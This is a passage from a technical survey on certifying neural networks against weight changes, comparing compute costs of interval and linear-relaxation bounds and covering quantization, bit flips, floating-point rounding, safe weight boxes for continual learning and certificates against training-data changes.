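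Training for robustness to weight perturbations could reduce accuracy more or less than training for robustness to input perturbations. Uncertain weights widen the intervals at every altered layer, which pushes training harder to shrink the weights in later layers. But training can also reduce the relative size of a fixed ε by making the altered weights larger, which it cannot do with the pixels of an image. The CIFAR-10 networks of Tsai and colleagues lost between 8 and 21 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, but their training loss uses the norm-product bound, so those figures do not measure how much accuracy IBP training would lose.

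## What do the certificates cost to compute?

Tsai and colleagues argue that training with the certification bound of Weng and colleagues "requires additional optimization subroutine and computation costs" compared with their own formula. They don't name the subroutine or give a running time for Weng and colleagues' method. The subroutine is presumably the method's only search, a bisection over ε that recomputes the bounds at every step.

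### When does a certificate need a search?

One calculation is enough when ε is fixed, as in training or when checking rounding to a known step size.

The search is unavoidable when the goal is to find the certified radius. In their work on rounding, Weng and colleagues limited how far each layer's weights could move, usually to the median certified radius of 100 training images. Computing that median takes 100 searches per layer.

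The number of steps a search takes depends on how small the radius is. For layer 7 of the ten-layer MNIST network, the certified radius is about 0.000002. A search that starts between 0 and 1 fails to certify any midpoint until about the nineteenth, so twenty steps give only a rough value. Bisecting the exponent is quicker. A search that starts between 10⁻⁸ and 1 and tests the geometric mean at each step finds the radius to within 8% in eight steps.

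The norm-product bound avoids the search if a single layer changes, but not if several layers of a deep network do.

### Counting multiply-adds

The figures below are counts of multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), so the comparison doesn't depend on the computer or the program. They are for the MNIST network with layer widths 784, 1,024, 512, 256, 256, 256 and 10, with the first layer altered.

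An ordinary forward pass uses each weight once:

784 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 1,591,808.

IBP takes about two passes, because each layer needs one matrix product for the midpoints and another for the half-widths. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) gives the same estimate for altered inputs. Here the first layer's input is known exactly, so that layer needs only one product, and the total is about 2.4 million multiply-adds, or 1.5 passes. Letting the later weights change as well adds very little computation if each layer has a single ε, because the extra terms in the midpoint-radius formula are the same for every unit in a layer. A separate ε for every weight would require further matrix products.

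Linear relaxation takes far more computation because it runs a backward calculation for every layer after the altered one. To bound layer 3, for example, it scales the columns of that layer's 256-by-512 weight matrix by the ReLU slopes and multiplies the result by layer 2's 512-by-1,024 matrix, whereas bounding layer 2 requires only the scaling.

| Layer to bound | Matrix products | Multiply-adds (millions) |
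|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 × 512 × 1,024 | 134.2 |
| 4 | 256 × 256 × 512 + 256 × 512 × 1,024 | 167.8 |
| 5 | 256 × 256 × 256 + 256 × 256 × 512 + 256 × 512 × 1,024 | 184.5 |
| 6 | 10 × (256 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 512 + 512 × 1,024) | 7.9 |
| Total | | 494.4 |

Computing the bounds for one ε therefore takes about 494 million multiply-adds, or 310 forward passes, and twenty bisection steps take about 6,200 passes. These figures exclude the scaling and the final sums, which add a percent or two. They are for Fast-Lin, whose equal slopes allow the same coefficient matrix to be used for both the upper and the lower bound. CROWN's unequal slopes require two matrices for each hidden layer, which raises the total for one ε to about 981 million multiply-adds.

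Each search for the first layer takes 6,200 passes, so 100 searches take 620,000. A training step on one image takes roughly as much arithmetic as three passes, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much as computing the outputs. The 100 searches therefore take as much arithmetic as about three and a half epochs of training on MNIST's 60,000 training images.

The norm-product bound needs one forward pass per image, which supplies the margins and the 1-norm of the altered layer's input. The row sums of layers 2 to 5 take 786,432 additions, and the differences between pairs of output rows take about 11,500 more. Together these take about as much computation as half a forward pass, and they are computed only once per model. Each radius then takes one division.

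Tsai and colleagues are therefore right about how much computation is needed compared with linear relaxation, which takes hundreds of times as much arithmetic. The difference from IBP at a fixed ε is at most a factor of two.

### Where the 310 passes go

The hidden layers account for 98% of the computation in linear relaxation, and using IBP to compute their intervals avoids most of it. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this combination, called CROWN-IBP, for altered inputs. On the counted network, IBP plus one backward calculation from the ten logits takes about 10.2 million multiply-adds, or 6.4 passes.

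The backward calculation also grows with the number of outputs. Xu and colleagues reduce it with loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly, so the calculation starts from one number instead of one logit per class. This would cut the backward part here from 7.9 million to about 0.8 million multiply-adds.

The position of the altered layer matters even more, because only the layers after it need bounds.

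| Altered layer | Multiply-adds per ε (millions) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 494.4 | 310 |
| 2 | 86.5 | 54 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 or 6 | No matrix products | Close to 0 |

These figures exclude the ordinary forward pass that computes the layer's input, which runs only once per image. For the last three layers, even a twenty-step search takes little compute.

### A tighter formula at the same price

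The norm-product bound can be improved without extra computation per image. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* describes ForwAbs, a substitute for IBP that takes less computation and was designed for altered inputs. It carries only the interval widths forward, multiplying them at each layer by the absolute values of the weights, and ignores the narrowing when ReLU cuts off negative values.

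The same idea works for weights if only one layer changes. Every unit in that layer starts with the half-width ε‖a‖₁, and every later step is a multiplication, so ε and ‖a‖₁ remain common factors. A program can therefore set each starting half-width to 1, carry the half-widths to the output once per model, and multiply the result by ‖a‖₁ for each image. It still finds the radius by division.

In the example network, the widths after the second layer are 1 and 0.5. They add to 1.5 at the margin, so the certified radius is 1/1.5 = 2/3, compared with 0.5 for the norm-product bound. As with plain intervals, the radius is never smaller than the norm-product radius.

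### Measured times

Running time isn't proportional to the amount of arithmetic, because graphics processors (GPUs) multiply large matrices much more efficiently than they run many small steps. A computation with 310 passes' worth of arithmetic may therefore take far less than 310 times as long as one pass.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives times per image for altered inputs on one GPU: 0.006 seconds for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP and 0.25 for CROWN. CROWN took about 42 times as long as IBP, while on the counted network it would need about 400 times as much arithmetic. The ratios need not agree because the networks differ, but both show that most of CROWN's computation is in the backward calculations for the hidden layers.

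The published times for altered weights come mainly from Zubair and colleagues, who used MATLAB on a machine with 64 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. They plot the average time per image for each size of weight change. The table gives the top of each plotted range, so the longest times are at or somewhat below these values. The plots for the fully connected MNIST network and for VGG19 also include the two older methods.

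| Network and altered layer | Weights in layer | Top of plotted range (seconds per image) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, layer 1 | 802,816 | 15 |
| MNIST, fully connected, layers 2 to 6 | 2,560 to 524,288 | 1 to 4 |
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 1 | 72 | 800 |
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 2 | 1,152 | 6,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 3 | 4,608 | 250 |
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 4 | 18,432 | 60 |
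| MNIST, convolutional, layer 5 | 73,728 | 20 |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 102,760,448 | 8,000 |
| VGG19, last fully connected layer | 4,096,000 | 300 |

ModelStar took 120 minutes per image to analyze a change of 1% of the weight range in VGG19's first fully connected layer, or 40 hours for the 20 test images. In some cases with smaller changes, it took about twice as long as the method of Weng and colleagues.

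On the fully connected MNIST network, ModelStar was about as fast as the older method, or faster, for changes in the early layers, but slower for changes in the later layers. The operation counts help explain this, because linear relaxation takes 310 passes for the first layer and almost no computation for the fifth. When two layers changed together, ModelStar's plotted times reached tens of seconds, and the older method was faster.

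### Why star sets take so long

Most of ModelStar's running time goes to solving linear programs. Each unit before a ReLU can need two, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. In the MNIST network with an altered first layer, the units in layers 2 to 5 require up to 2 × (512 + 256 + 256 + 256) = 2,560 linear programs. Another nine compare the correct class with each of the other classes.

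Each program is also large, with at least 1,024 variables, one for each unit in the altered layer, plus another for every unstable ReLU. A larger ε makes more units unstable, which is why the times for early layers rise steeply as ε grows.

When the perturbed layer is late in the network, a larger ε can reduce the computation time. Few ReLU layers remain after it, so comparing rival classes takes most of the time, and ModelStar stops at the first rival it cannot rule out. A failed certificate may therefore take less time than a successful one, and the average time depends on how many images fail.

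The second convolutional layer took longer than the first, although its star set passes through one fewer ReLU layer. Zubair and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weights, because each weight adds a direction to the set and the second layer has 1,152 weights while the first has 72.

However, the number of directions can't explain the third layer's shorter times. After boxing, its star set has up to 1,568 directions, more than the second layer's 1,152, but its longest times are less than a tenth as long. Each direction in a boxed set affects only one unit, whereas a filter weight affects many and so makes the linear programs denser. Boxing probably saves a lot of time, but the experiments don't isolate its effect, because the third layer's set also passes through one fewer ReLU layer and the tests used smaller weight changes there.

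### What uses the memory?

IBP stores two numbers per unit, while linear relaxation stores a coefficient for every pair of an output and a unit it depends on. In the counted network, the largest such matrix has 512 × 1,024 entries and takes up about 2 MB at four bytes per number. Each image needs its own matrix because the ReLU slopes differ between images, so a batch of 32 images takes about 67 MB for this matrix alone.

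The method of Xu and colleagues, which treats every weight as an input, can need much more memory. The coefficient matrix for a node has one row for each output entry and one column for each entry in the node. Bounding the 512 units of layer 2 against the 802,816 weights of layer 1 therefore requires 411 million coefficients, or about 1.6 GB for one image. Weng and colleagues avoid this by keeping one coefficient per unit of the altered layer instead of one per weight.

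ModelStar saves memory in the same way. At eight bytes per number, merging the changes in each row shrinks the first layer's star set from about 6.6 GB to about 8 MB. For VGG19's first fully connected layer, the unmerged set would take about 3.4 TB, almost seven times the memory of the machine Zubair and colleagues used.

Altering a second layer multiplies the number of directions before boxing reduces it again. If layers 3 and 4 of the MNIST network change, the 256 directions from layer 3 and the 65,536 altered weights of layer 4 form 16.8 million products, which boxing replaces with at most 256 directions.

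### What do the bounds add to training time?

Tsai and colleagues timed training on the MNIST network with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. An epoch took 5.125 seconds with the ordinary loss and 6.69 seconds with their robust loss, which is 31% more, or about half a minute over 20 epochs. They call the two times comparable, which is fair, but they did not time any training with the certification bound, so the comparison doesn't test their claim about it.

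A count suggests that IBP would have cost about the same. The network has 110,912 weights, of which 100,352 are in the first layer. That layer's input is the image itself, so the ordinary loss and either robust loss can share its products. With all layers altered, the later layers then need two products for the norm-product loss and three for IBP:

- **Norm-product loss:** 100,352 + 2 × 10,560 = 121,472 multiply-adds per image
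- **IBP loss:** 100,352 + 3 × 10,560 = 132,032 multiply-adds per image

IBP takes 9% more arithmetic, before counting the row and column sums that the norm-product loss also needs.

The measured 31% may not carry over to larger networks. If each epoch covers all 60,000 training images in batches of 32, an ordinary step takes about 2.7 milliseconds. That step needs about 11 million multiply-adds, which the GPU can finish in a small fraction of a millisecond. Most of the time therefore goes to fixed overhead, such as loading data and starting each operation, which depends more on the program than on the bound.

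There are larger experiments on altered inputs rather than altered weights. Zhang and colleagues report that linear relaxation can make training hundreds of times slower, depending on the network, which is consistent with the count of 310 passes. On a small four-layer MNIST network, even a version of linear relaxation that uses random projections to reduce computation was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory.

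*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports times for training with CROWN-IBP on a single GPU. An epoch took 30.0 seconds at ε = 0 (ordinary training), 78.5 seconds while ε was rising, and 54.8 seconds after ε reached its target. If the last phase used interval bounds alone, as CROWN-IBP usually does, these bounds made an epoch 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, and the backward calculation used while ε was rising added another 43%.

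The whole run took 160 epochs and about three hours. Earlier CROWN-IBP runs in the same comparison took 2,000 and 3,200 epochs, so a long schedule can add far more training time than the choice between the two bounds. The paper's method adds regularisers to IBP to make the short schedule work. On CIFAR-10 it took 9% to 13% longer than plain IBP and 12% to 23% less time than CROWN-IBP.

Training against altered weights should have similar ratios, because the extra interval terms add little computation when each layer has a single ε. No one has published timings that confirm this for IBP.

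### What does the extra computation buy?

The table shows how much computation each method needs on the MNIST network and the radius it certifies on the example network. In both networks, only the first layer changes.

| Method | Cost per image on the MNIST network | Search needed for the radius | Certified radius, example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-product bound | 1 pass | No | 0.5 |
| Widths carried forward once per model | 1 pass | No | 0.667 |
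| IBP | 1.5 passes per ε | Yes | 0.667 |
| IBP, then one backward calculation | 6.4 passes per ε | Yes | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 310 passes per ε | Yes | 2 |
| ModelStar | Up to 2,569 linear programs per ε | Yes | 2 |

For comparison, smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 passes, and a weight PGD attack with 200 steps takes about 600.

The single backward calculation offers the best tradeoff between tolerance and computation in this table, recovering the full tolerance of 2 with about four times the computation of IBP. But the example favors this method because all the ReLUs are stable, so the wider intervals from IBP don't weaken the certificate. In a deep network with many unstable units, methods that use more computation can certify much more. For the first layer of the MNIST network, ModelStar certified more than three times as many images as linear relaxation in similar or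 less time.

More computation doesn't always give a better bound. For the last layer, the norm-product bound already gives the true tolerance, so no method can improve on it. For networks trained with IBP, a bound that takes more computation may even be worse. Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with IBP against altered inputs and measured the share of test images left without a certificate. At the second-largest of the four perturbation sizes, this share was 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with a method equivalent to Fast-Lin.

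The choice of lines is part of the reason CROWN-IBP can give looser bounds than IBP. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* tested both on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP. With CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lower line, CROWN-IBP's average lower bound on the margin was −12.0, compared with 2.13 for IBP. With lines that are always at least as tight as the interval bounds, it was 2.15, so the backward calculation improved on IBP by only about 1%.

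*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed so that their outputs can change only at a limited rate, describes a single forward pass as the least computation currently known to give a guarantee against altered inputs. The norm-product bound takes the same amount of computation for altered weights, but it works on any trained network, including ones whose large norms make the radius nearly useless.

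A sound certificate is valid whichever method produced it, so a user can start with the method that needs the least compute and run a 
slower one only on the images the first fails to certify. If the first method takes c passes per image, the second takes C, and the first certifies a share p of the images, this saves compute whenever c is less than pC. The norm-product bound takes one pass and linear relaxation takes 310, so running the norm-product bound first saves compute if it certifies more than one image in 310.

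## Which real changes to a model do the certificates cover?

A certificate for weight changes of up to ε applies to a deployed model only if the real change stays within ε. Real changes vary widely in size. Rounding to 8 bits changes a weight by a fraction of a percent of its layer's weight range, while one flipped bit can change it by half the range or more.

### Rounding to fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by replacing each weight with the nearest of a fixed set of values. With b bits there are 2ᵇ values. If they are evenly spaced from the layer's smallest weight to its largest, rounding moves a weight by at most half a step:

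largest rounding error = weight range / (2 · (2ᵇ − 1)).

Rounding to 8 bits can move a weight by up to 1/510 of the range, or about 0.196%. ModelStar's certificates for the first layer of the fully connected MNIST network cover changes of up to 0.03%. Rounding to 10 bits can move a weight by up to 0.049%, so the certificates cover rounding only to 11 bits or more. The table repeats the calculation for other layers that Zubair et al. and Tumlin et al. tested.

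| Altered layer | Largest change, % of range | Images certified | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 1 | 0.5 | 20 of 20 | 7 |
| MNIST, convolutional, layer 2 | 0.2 | 20 of 20 | 8 |
| MNIST, fully connected, layer 4 | 0.2 | 69 of 100 | 8 |
| MNIST, fully connected, layer 1 | 0.03 | 189 of 200 | 11 |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 0.01 | 15 of 20 | 13 |

Some layers therefore tolerate 8-bit rounding for most or all of the tested images, but only if the other layers keep full precision. Quantization normally rounds every layer. When ModelStar altered the third and fourth fully connected layers together, the tests stopped at 0.03% of the third layer's range, which again corresponds to 11 bits.

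The rounding error also depends on the quantization scheme. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* uses one with values spaced symmetrically around zero, with a step of 1/127 of the largest absolute weight for 8 bits. If the weights run from −1 to 0.5, part of the scale goes unused, and the largest error rises to 0.26% of the weights' range.

In practice, rounding errors largely cancel. If 784 equally active inputs feed a unit and the errors are independent, the worst-case shift that a certificate must cover is about 48 times the standard deviation of the actual shift. A network can therefore keep its accuracy when its weights are rounded to 8 bits, even if no certificate covers the change.

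If the input is known and the network has already been quantized, a developer can more simply run the network and see whether the prediction has changed. A weight certificate is more useful before the rounding is fixed, such as when choosing the number of bits. Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*. For a finite dataset, they bound the largest discrepancy between the original network and any quantized version whose rounding stays within a chosen limit. Their bound also covers rounded inputs and activations.

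Untested inputs need other methods. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses verification to build a system that detects and corrects disagreements with the original network while the quantized one is running. If the inputs may be altered, a certificate for the original network isn't enough. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) point out that a network with verified robustness in floating point can become vulnerable after quantization, so they train and certify the quantized network directly.

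### Certified radii as limits on quantization

Weng and colleagues used certified radii to guide quantization. Their scheme gives a layer with d bits the values 0, ±q, ±2q and so on up to ±2^(d−2)q, which makes 129 values for 8 bits. An optimiser chooses the step q and a value for each weight so that the training loss is as low as possible, subject to

|Ŵ[i, j] − C[i, j]| ≤ ε_c for every weight in the layer.

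Here C holds the trained weights before quantization, and ε_c is a percentile of the layer's certified radii over 100 training images.

The experiments used fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers at 4, 6 and 8 bits. In an eight-layer network trained on SVHN, the limit improved test accuracy by around 10%, bringing it close to the unquantized network's. Accuracy varied little for percentiles up to the 90th and was slightly lower for higher ones.

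Much looser limits gave clearly worse results. A six-layer network with 6-bit weights reached 83.4% accuracy with the smallest of the 100 radii as its limit and 83% with the largest. Accuracy fell to 82.7%, 78.6% and 76.1% at two, five and ten times the largest radius.

The limit also improved training accuracy, even though a constraint can never lower the best achievable loss. Weng and colleagues explain that the optimiser finds only a local optimum with or without the limit, and that the limit leads it to a better one. The limit therefore acts as regularisation by keeping the search near weights that already perform well. Because accuracy depends so little on the percentile, a small limit chosen without any certificate might work just as well.

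The limit doesn't guarantee the quantized network's predictions. If the limit is the median radius, about half of the 100 training images have a smaller radius, so their certificates don't cover every change the limit allows. Test images have no certificates unless someone computes them separately.

The radii also apply only when a single layer changes, but the scheme rounds every layer. Suppose the logit of class A is the product of two weights from consecutive layers, both equal to 1, and the logit of class B is fixed at 0.5. Either weight can fall by 0.4 on its own, which leaves A's logit at 0.6. If both fall by 0.4, A's logit drops to 0.36 and B wins.

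The quantized weights might not obey the limit. The optimiser, ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), keeps two copies of the weights and uses a penalty to pull them together. One copy obeys the limit. The other takes only permitted values, but the step that rounds it to those values doesn't enforce the limit.

In some layers the two requirements conflict. For layer 7 of the ten-layer MNIST network, the certified radius is about 0.000002. Neighbouring values would have to be at most 0.000004 apart to keep every possible weight within the limit, so 129 of them would span only about 0.0005. Trained weights usually span a much wider range, in which case an 8-bit scheme could not keep them all within the limit.

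### Flipped bits

An attacker can flip bits in the memory that stores a model without having access to that memory. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker repeatedly reads rows of a memory chip until cells in a neighbouring row leak charge and change value.

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit flips. In the usual format for signed 8-bit integers, the seven lower bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit is worth −128, so flipping the top bit turns a stored 85 into −43. The table assumes a layer whose stored weights run from −127 to 127.

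| Flipped bit | Change in stored value | Change, % of weight range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 64 | 25.2 |
| 8 (sign) | 128 | 50.4 |

Flipping even the lowest bit moves a weight 13 times as far as the 0.03% that ModelStar certified in the first MNIST layer. A larger ε cannot cover flips of the sign bit, which move a weight by half the range. At that ε, the perturbation set contains the network in which every weight in the layer equals the midpoint of the range. If this is the last layer and it has no biases, all classes tie, so no sound method can issue a certificate.

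Floating-point weights are even more vulnerable to bit flips. A 32-bit format stores each number with an exponent, and flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* cites success rates of nearly 99% for attacks on floating-point networks, particularly attacks that change exponent bits.

A certificate for a whole layer covers some flips that change a weight by more than ε, because it allows every weight to change by up to ε at once. In a fully connected layer with input a, it guarantees that the prediction stays the same as long as no unit's sum moves by more than ε‖a‖₁. Changing a single weight by D moves one sum by D times the matching entry of a, so the certificate covers the change if the size of that product is at most ε‖a‖₁.

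Suppose an image has 100 equally bright pixels and the rest are black. A certificate at 0.03% of the range also covers a change of 3% in any single weight of the first layer. That includes a flip in any of the weight's three lowest bits, but not in any higher bit. Weights that multiply black pixels can change by any amount without affecting the model's output for this image.

The same reasoning applies to the small random errors of analogue chips. If each first-layer weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each unit's sum changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖a‖₂. For the same image and a layer of 1,024 units, all the sums stay within the certified limit with 99% probability if σ is at most about 0.068% of the range. The certificates therefore cover small errors in many weights far better than one large error.

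### What bit-flip verification proves

BFAVerifier, the tool in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, replaces the limit ε with a list of possible faults. The user chooses how many parameters, including biases, an attacker can alter and how many bits can flip in each. The default is one parameter, because common attack tools typically flip only one bit, and earlier work found that one well-chosen flip is enough on average.

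The possible values of a faulty weight can be far apart. A 4-bit weight stored as −1 becomes 7, −5, −3 or −2, depending on which bit flips. In a small network in the paper, changing one output weight from −1 to 7 raises the second logit from −0.14 to 1 while the first stays at 0, so the prediction changes.

BFAVerifier first encloses the possible values of a weight after bit flips in intervals and carries linear bounds through the network. An interval from −5 to 7 also contains many values that no single bit flip produces, so the tool can split it into smaller intervals to reduce the loss of precision. If the bounds prove the requirement, the tool stops.

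Otherwise, it translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Solving the program either proves that no permitted fault causes harm or finds one that does, so the method is sound and complete, although the program may take too long to solve. Wurm's barrier to small programs of this kind doesn't apply, because each weight can take only finitely many stored values.

A simple alternative is to build every faulty network and verify each one separately. The fully connected MNIST network of Zubair and colleagues has 1,591,808 weights, so at 8 bits per weight there are about 12.7 million possible single-bit flips and about 8 × 10¹³ possible pairs. In the BFAVerifier paper's own tests, the tool's bounding stage was up to 30 times faster than this approach and proved a similar number of cases.

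The tests used MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units, weights of 4 to 8 bits and faults of one to four bits. The tool proved that no attack could succeed on most of the ordinary networks in the benchmark. Each proof covers a region of inputs around an example as well as the faults, so it is broader than a weight certificate for one fixed input. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can write directly to memory and change any number of weights.

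### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in floating point

The certificates described so far treat sums and products as exact, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this rounding can make a certificate false, though its tests concern changes to inputs rather than weights. The certifier it examines multiplies the permitted input change by a constant and checks that the margin is larger than the result. The certifier computes in exact fractions, and its code has been formally proved correct.

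The proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. For each of three image classifiers, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that refute a certificate when the network runs in 32-bit floating point. The certified distances in these pairs were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances normally used to evaluate these models, he found no false certificate for any test image.

He then altered the models on purpose. In the MNIST model, he added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect with new biases in the output layer. This changes the outputs very little in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the huge intermediate values leave rounding errors that the new biases don't remove.

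| Altered model | Certified test images later refuted | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

Test accuracy hardly changed, with the MNIST model's falling from 98.40% to 98.33%. The search may have missed other failures, so the counts are lower limits. An attacker who supplies a model for certification could therefore prepare it so that some of its certificates are false.

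Weight certificates that assume exact arithmetic have the same gap. The norm-product bound has the same form as the check that Murray refuted, since both compare a constant times ε with the margin. The danger is greatest at the certified radius, because bisection raises ε until the proven margin is almost zero, and even a small rounding error can then exceed that margin.

Murray's remedy bounds the rounding error separately and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. For weight perturbations, this second bound would have to hold for every network in the perturbation set. The program that computes the certificate must also round its own bounds in the safe direction.

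In tests on altered inputs, the stricter check reduced the share of certified MNIST images from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but rose to 32.95% with measurements from a more precise run of the network. The method certified nothing for networks that run in 16-bit floating point.

Converting stored weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point can change a weight near 0.05 by about 0.000015, which is more than seven times the certified radius for layer 7 of the ten-layer MNIST network.

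### A box of safe weights for later training

Further training can move weights a long way, but a developer can limit how far they move. The method starts with a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. A certifier proves that every network in the box is accurate enough on the old task. After each training step on new data, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit. The guarantee then holds for any new data and any training algorithm.

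The box doesn't have to be centred on the trained weights. If only the first weight of the example network can change, from a lower limit w_L to an upper limit w_U, interval bounds certify the prediction when

w_L > 0.5 · w_U.

The weight's trained value is 2, and a box centred on it can run from just above 4/3 to just below 8/3. The widest box that contains 2 runs from 2 to just below 4. It is 50% wider than the centred box, but it doesn't let the weight decrease. If the new task needs a value of 1.5, a narrower box from 1.4 to 2.7 is more useful.

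*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight an interval with a centre and a radius. For each task, it first trains the centres with the ordinary loss, then shrinks the radii until interval bounds certify a chosen share of the current training accuracy. The intervals for the next task must lie inside these, so the guarantees for all earlier tasks remain valid.

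In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the model finished training on the first task with 95.3% accuracy. With a threshold of 95%, the method guarantees that accuracy on this task will not fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves a smaller box for new tasks.

The table gives average accuracy over five tasks of two classes each, in three settings. In the easiest, the network is given the task each image belongs to. In the second, it isn't given the task, but every task uses the same two labels. In the third, it must choose among all ten classes.

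| Data and setting | InterContiNet | Best other continual method | Plain training in sequence | Training on all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 98.93% | 97.03% | 96.27% | 99.74% |
| MNIST, shared labels | 77.77% | 84.41% | 64.58% | 99.03% |
| MNIST, all ten classes | 40.73% | 49.37% | 19.01% | 98.49% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 72.64% | 93.03% | 64.74% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, shared labels | 69.48% | 76.97% | 69.22% | 90.54% |
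| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 19.07% | 17.38% | 15.56% | 82.72% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy in several of these settings, most of all on CIFAR-10 when the task is known. None of the methods handles all ten classes well. Wołczyk and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used AlexNet, an older convolutional network and the largest architecture they tested. They avoided newer networks because most use batch normalization, which rescales activations with running averages that later training can change unpredictably.

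The guarantees apply to training images, so accuracy on new images can fall below the stated level. During training, the certified accuracy is an estimate from the last few batches, so a strict guarantee requires one more pass over the whole training set with the final box of weights.

### Larger boxes and finished models

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest safe box around a trained model. They widen the box by gradient steps while a penalty keeps the certified accuracy above the required level. Because accuracy changes in jumps, they optimise a smooth substitute and then certify the real accuracy over the finished box.

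The widest boxes were not the most useful because, as the search continued, it mostly widened the limits for weights that had little effect and left the important weights almost fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and lets later training use whichever one gives the lowest loss on the new task or lies closest to the proposed weights.

A small sample of the next task's data can also show which weights will need to change. In tests on MNIST with all ten classes, a box chosen without this sample limited accuracy on the second task to 20%. Using the sample to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised that accuracy to 73%. The best result without any data from the next task was 39%.

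Extending the guarantee to new inputs from the old task requires subtracting an allowance for the limited sample. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 4.8 percentage points. The inequality applies only if the examples were not used to train the model or choose the box. The published algorithm computes the box from the training data, so a developer should certify the finished box again on fresh examples.

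In a timing test with two MNIST tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds and ordinary training took 16. The MNIST network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, all of which could change. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a much larger network, ResNet18, but after the first task only the classifier on top of it was changed and certified.

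They took the same approach with embedding models from OpenAI, Voyage and others, which turn a text into a vector of numbers. They froze the embedding model and trained a single linear layer to recognise hate speech from its vectors. After certifying a box for this layer on one dataset, they updated the layer on five others. They report useful guarantees for the original dataset, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one. A second test, on sentiment in several languages, gave similar results.

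A single linear layer is easy to certify because interval bounds are exact for each text, but the certified accuracy over the whole dataset may still be lower than the true worst-case accuracy.

The guarantee does not cover changes to the embedding model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle be applied to models of any size, but they acknowledge that interval bounds loosen with depth and width. In a deep network, all but the last few layers may become effectively frozen.

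### When the training data may have changed

A safe box restricts future training. Sosnin and colleagues instead ask which weights a given training procedure could have produced if some of the data had been different. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows training step by step and computes a set containing all the weights the altered data could produce. A weight certificate over the final set then shows which predictions are the same for every network in the set.

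An attacker may poison the training data by altering examples slightly or inserting arbitrary ones. A person may also ask for their data to be removed, and the certificate shows which predictions the removal cannot affect. The method also covers replacing one person's data, which Sosnin and colleagues use to reduce the noise that differential privacy adds to predictions to protect individuals.

Replacing one example can have only a small direct effect on a weight. Suppose each example's gradient lies between −1 and 1, a batch contains 100 examples and the learning rate is 0.1. The replacement then changes the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the weight by at most 0.002. But every later gradient depends on the changed weight, so the uncertainty in the weight carries over into all later steps.

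Plain intervals can exaggerate this effect. Suppose the loss is w²/2, so the gradient is w, and a step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.9. Two training runs that start 0.002 apart are only about 0.00001 apart after 50 steps. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so the interval's width grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step and reaches about 0.23.

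Sosnin and colleagues therefore also use mixed-integer programs, which give tighter bounds but take more computation. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) uses programs that can also represent products of two unknowns, such as a weight and an activation that both depend on the altered data.

These certificates apply to a particular training procedure, because changing the learning rate or the starting weights changes the set of weights that training can reach. The certificates also don't cover changes to the weights after training, so rounding or a memory fault would need a separate certificate that starts from the whole reachable set.

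### How far do the guarantees reach for language models?

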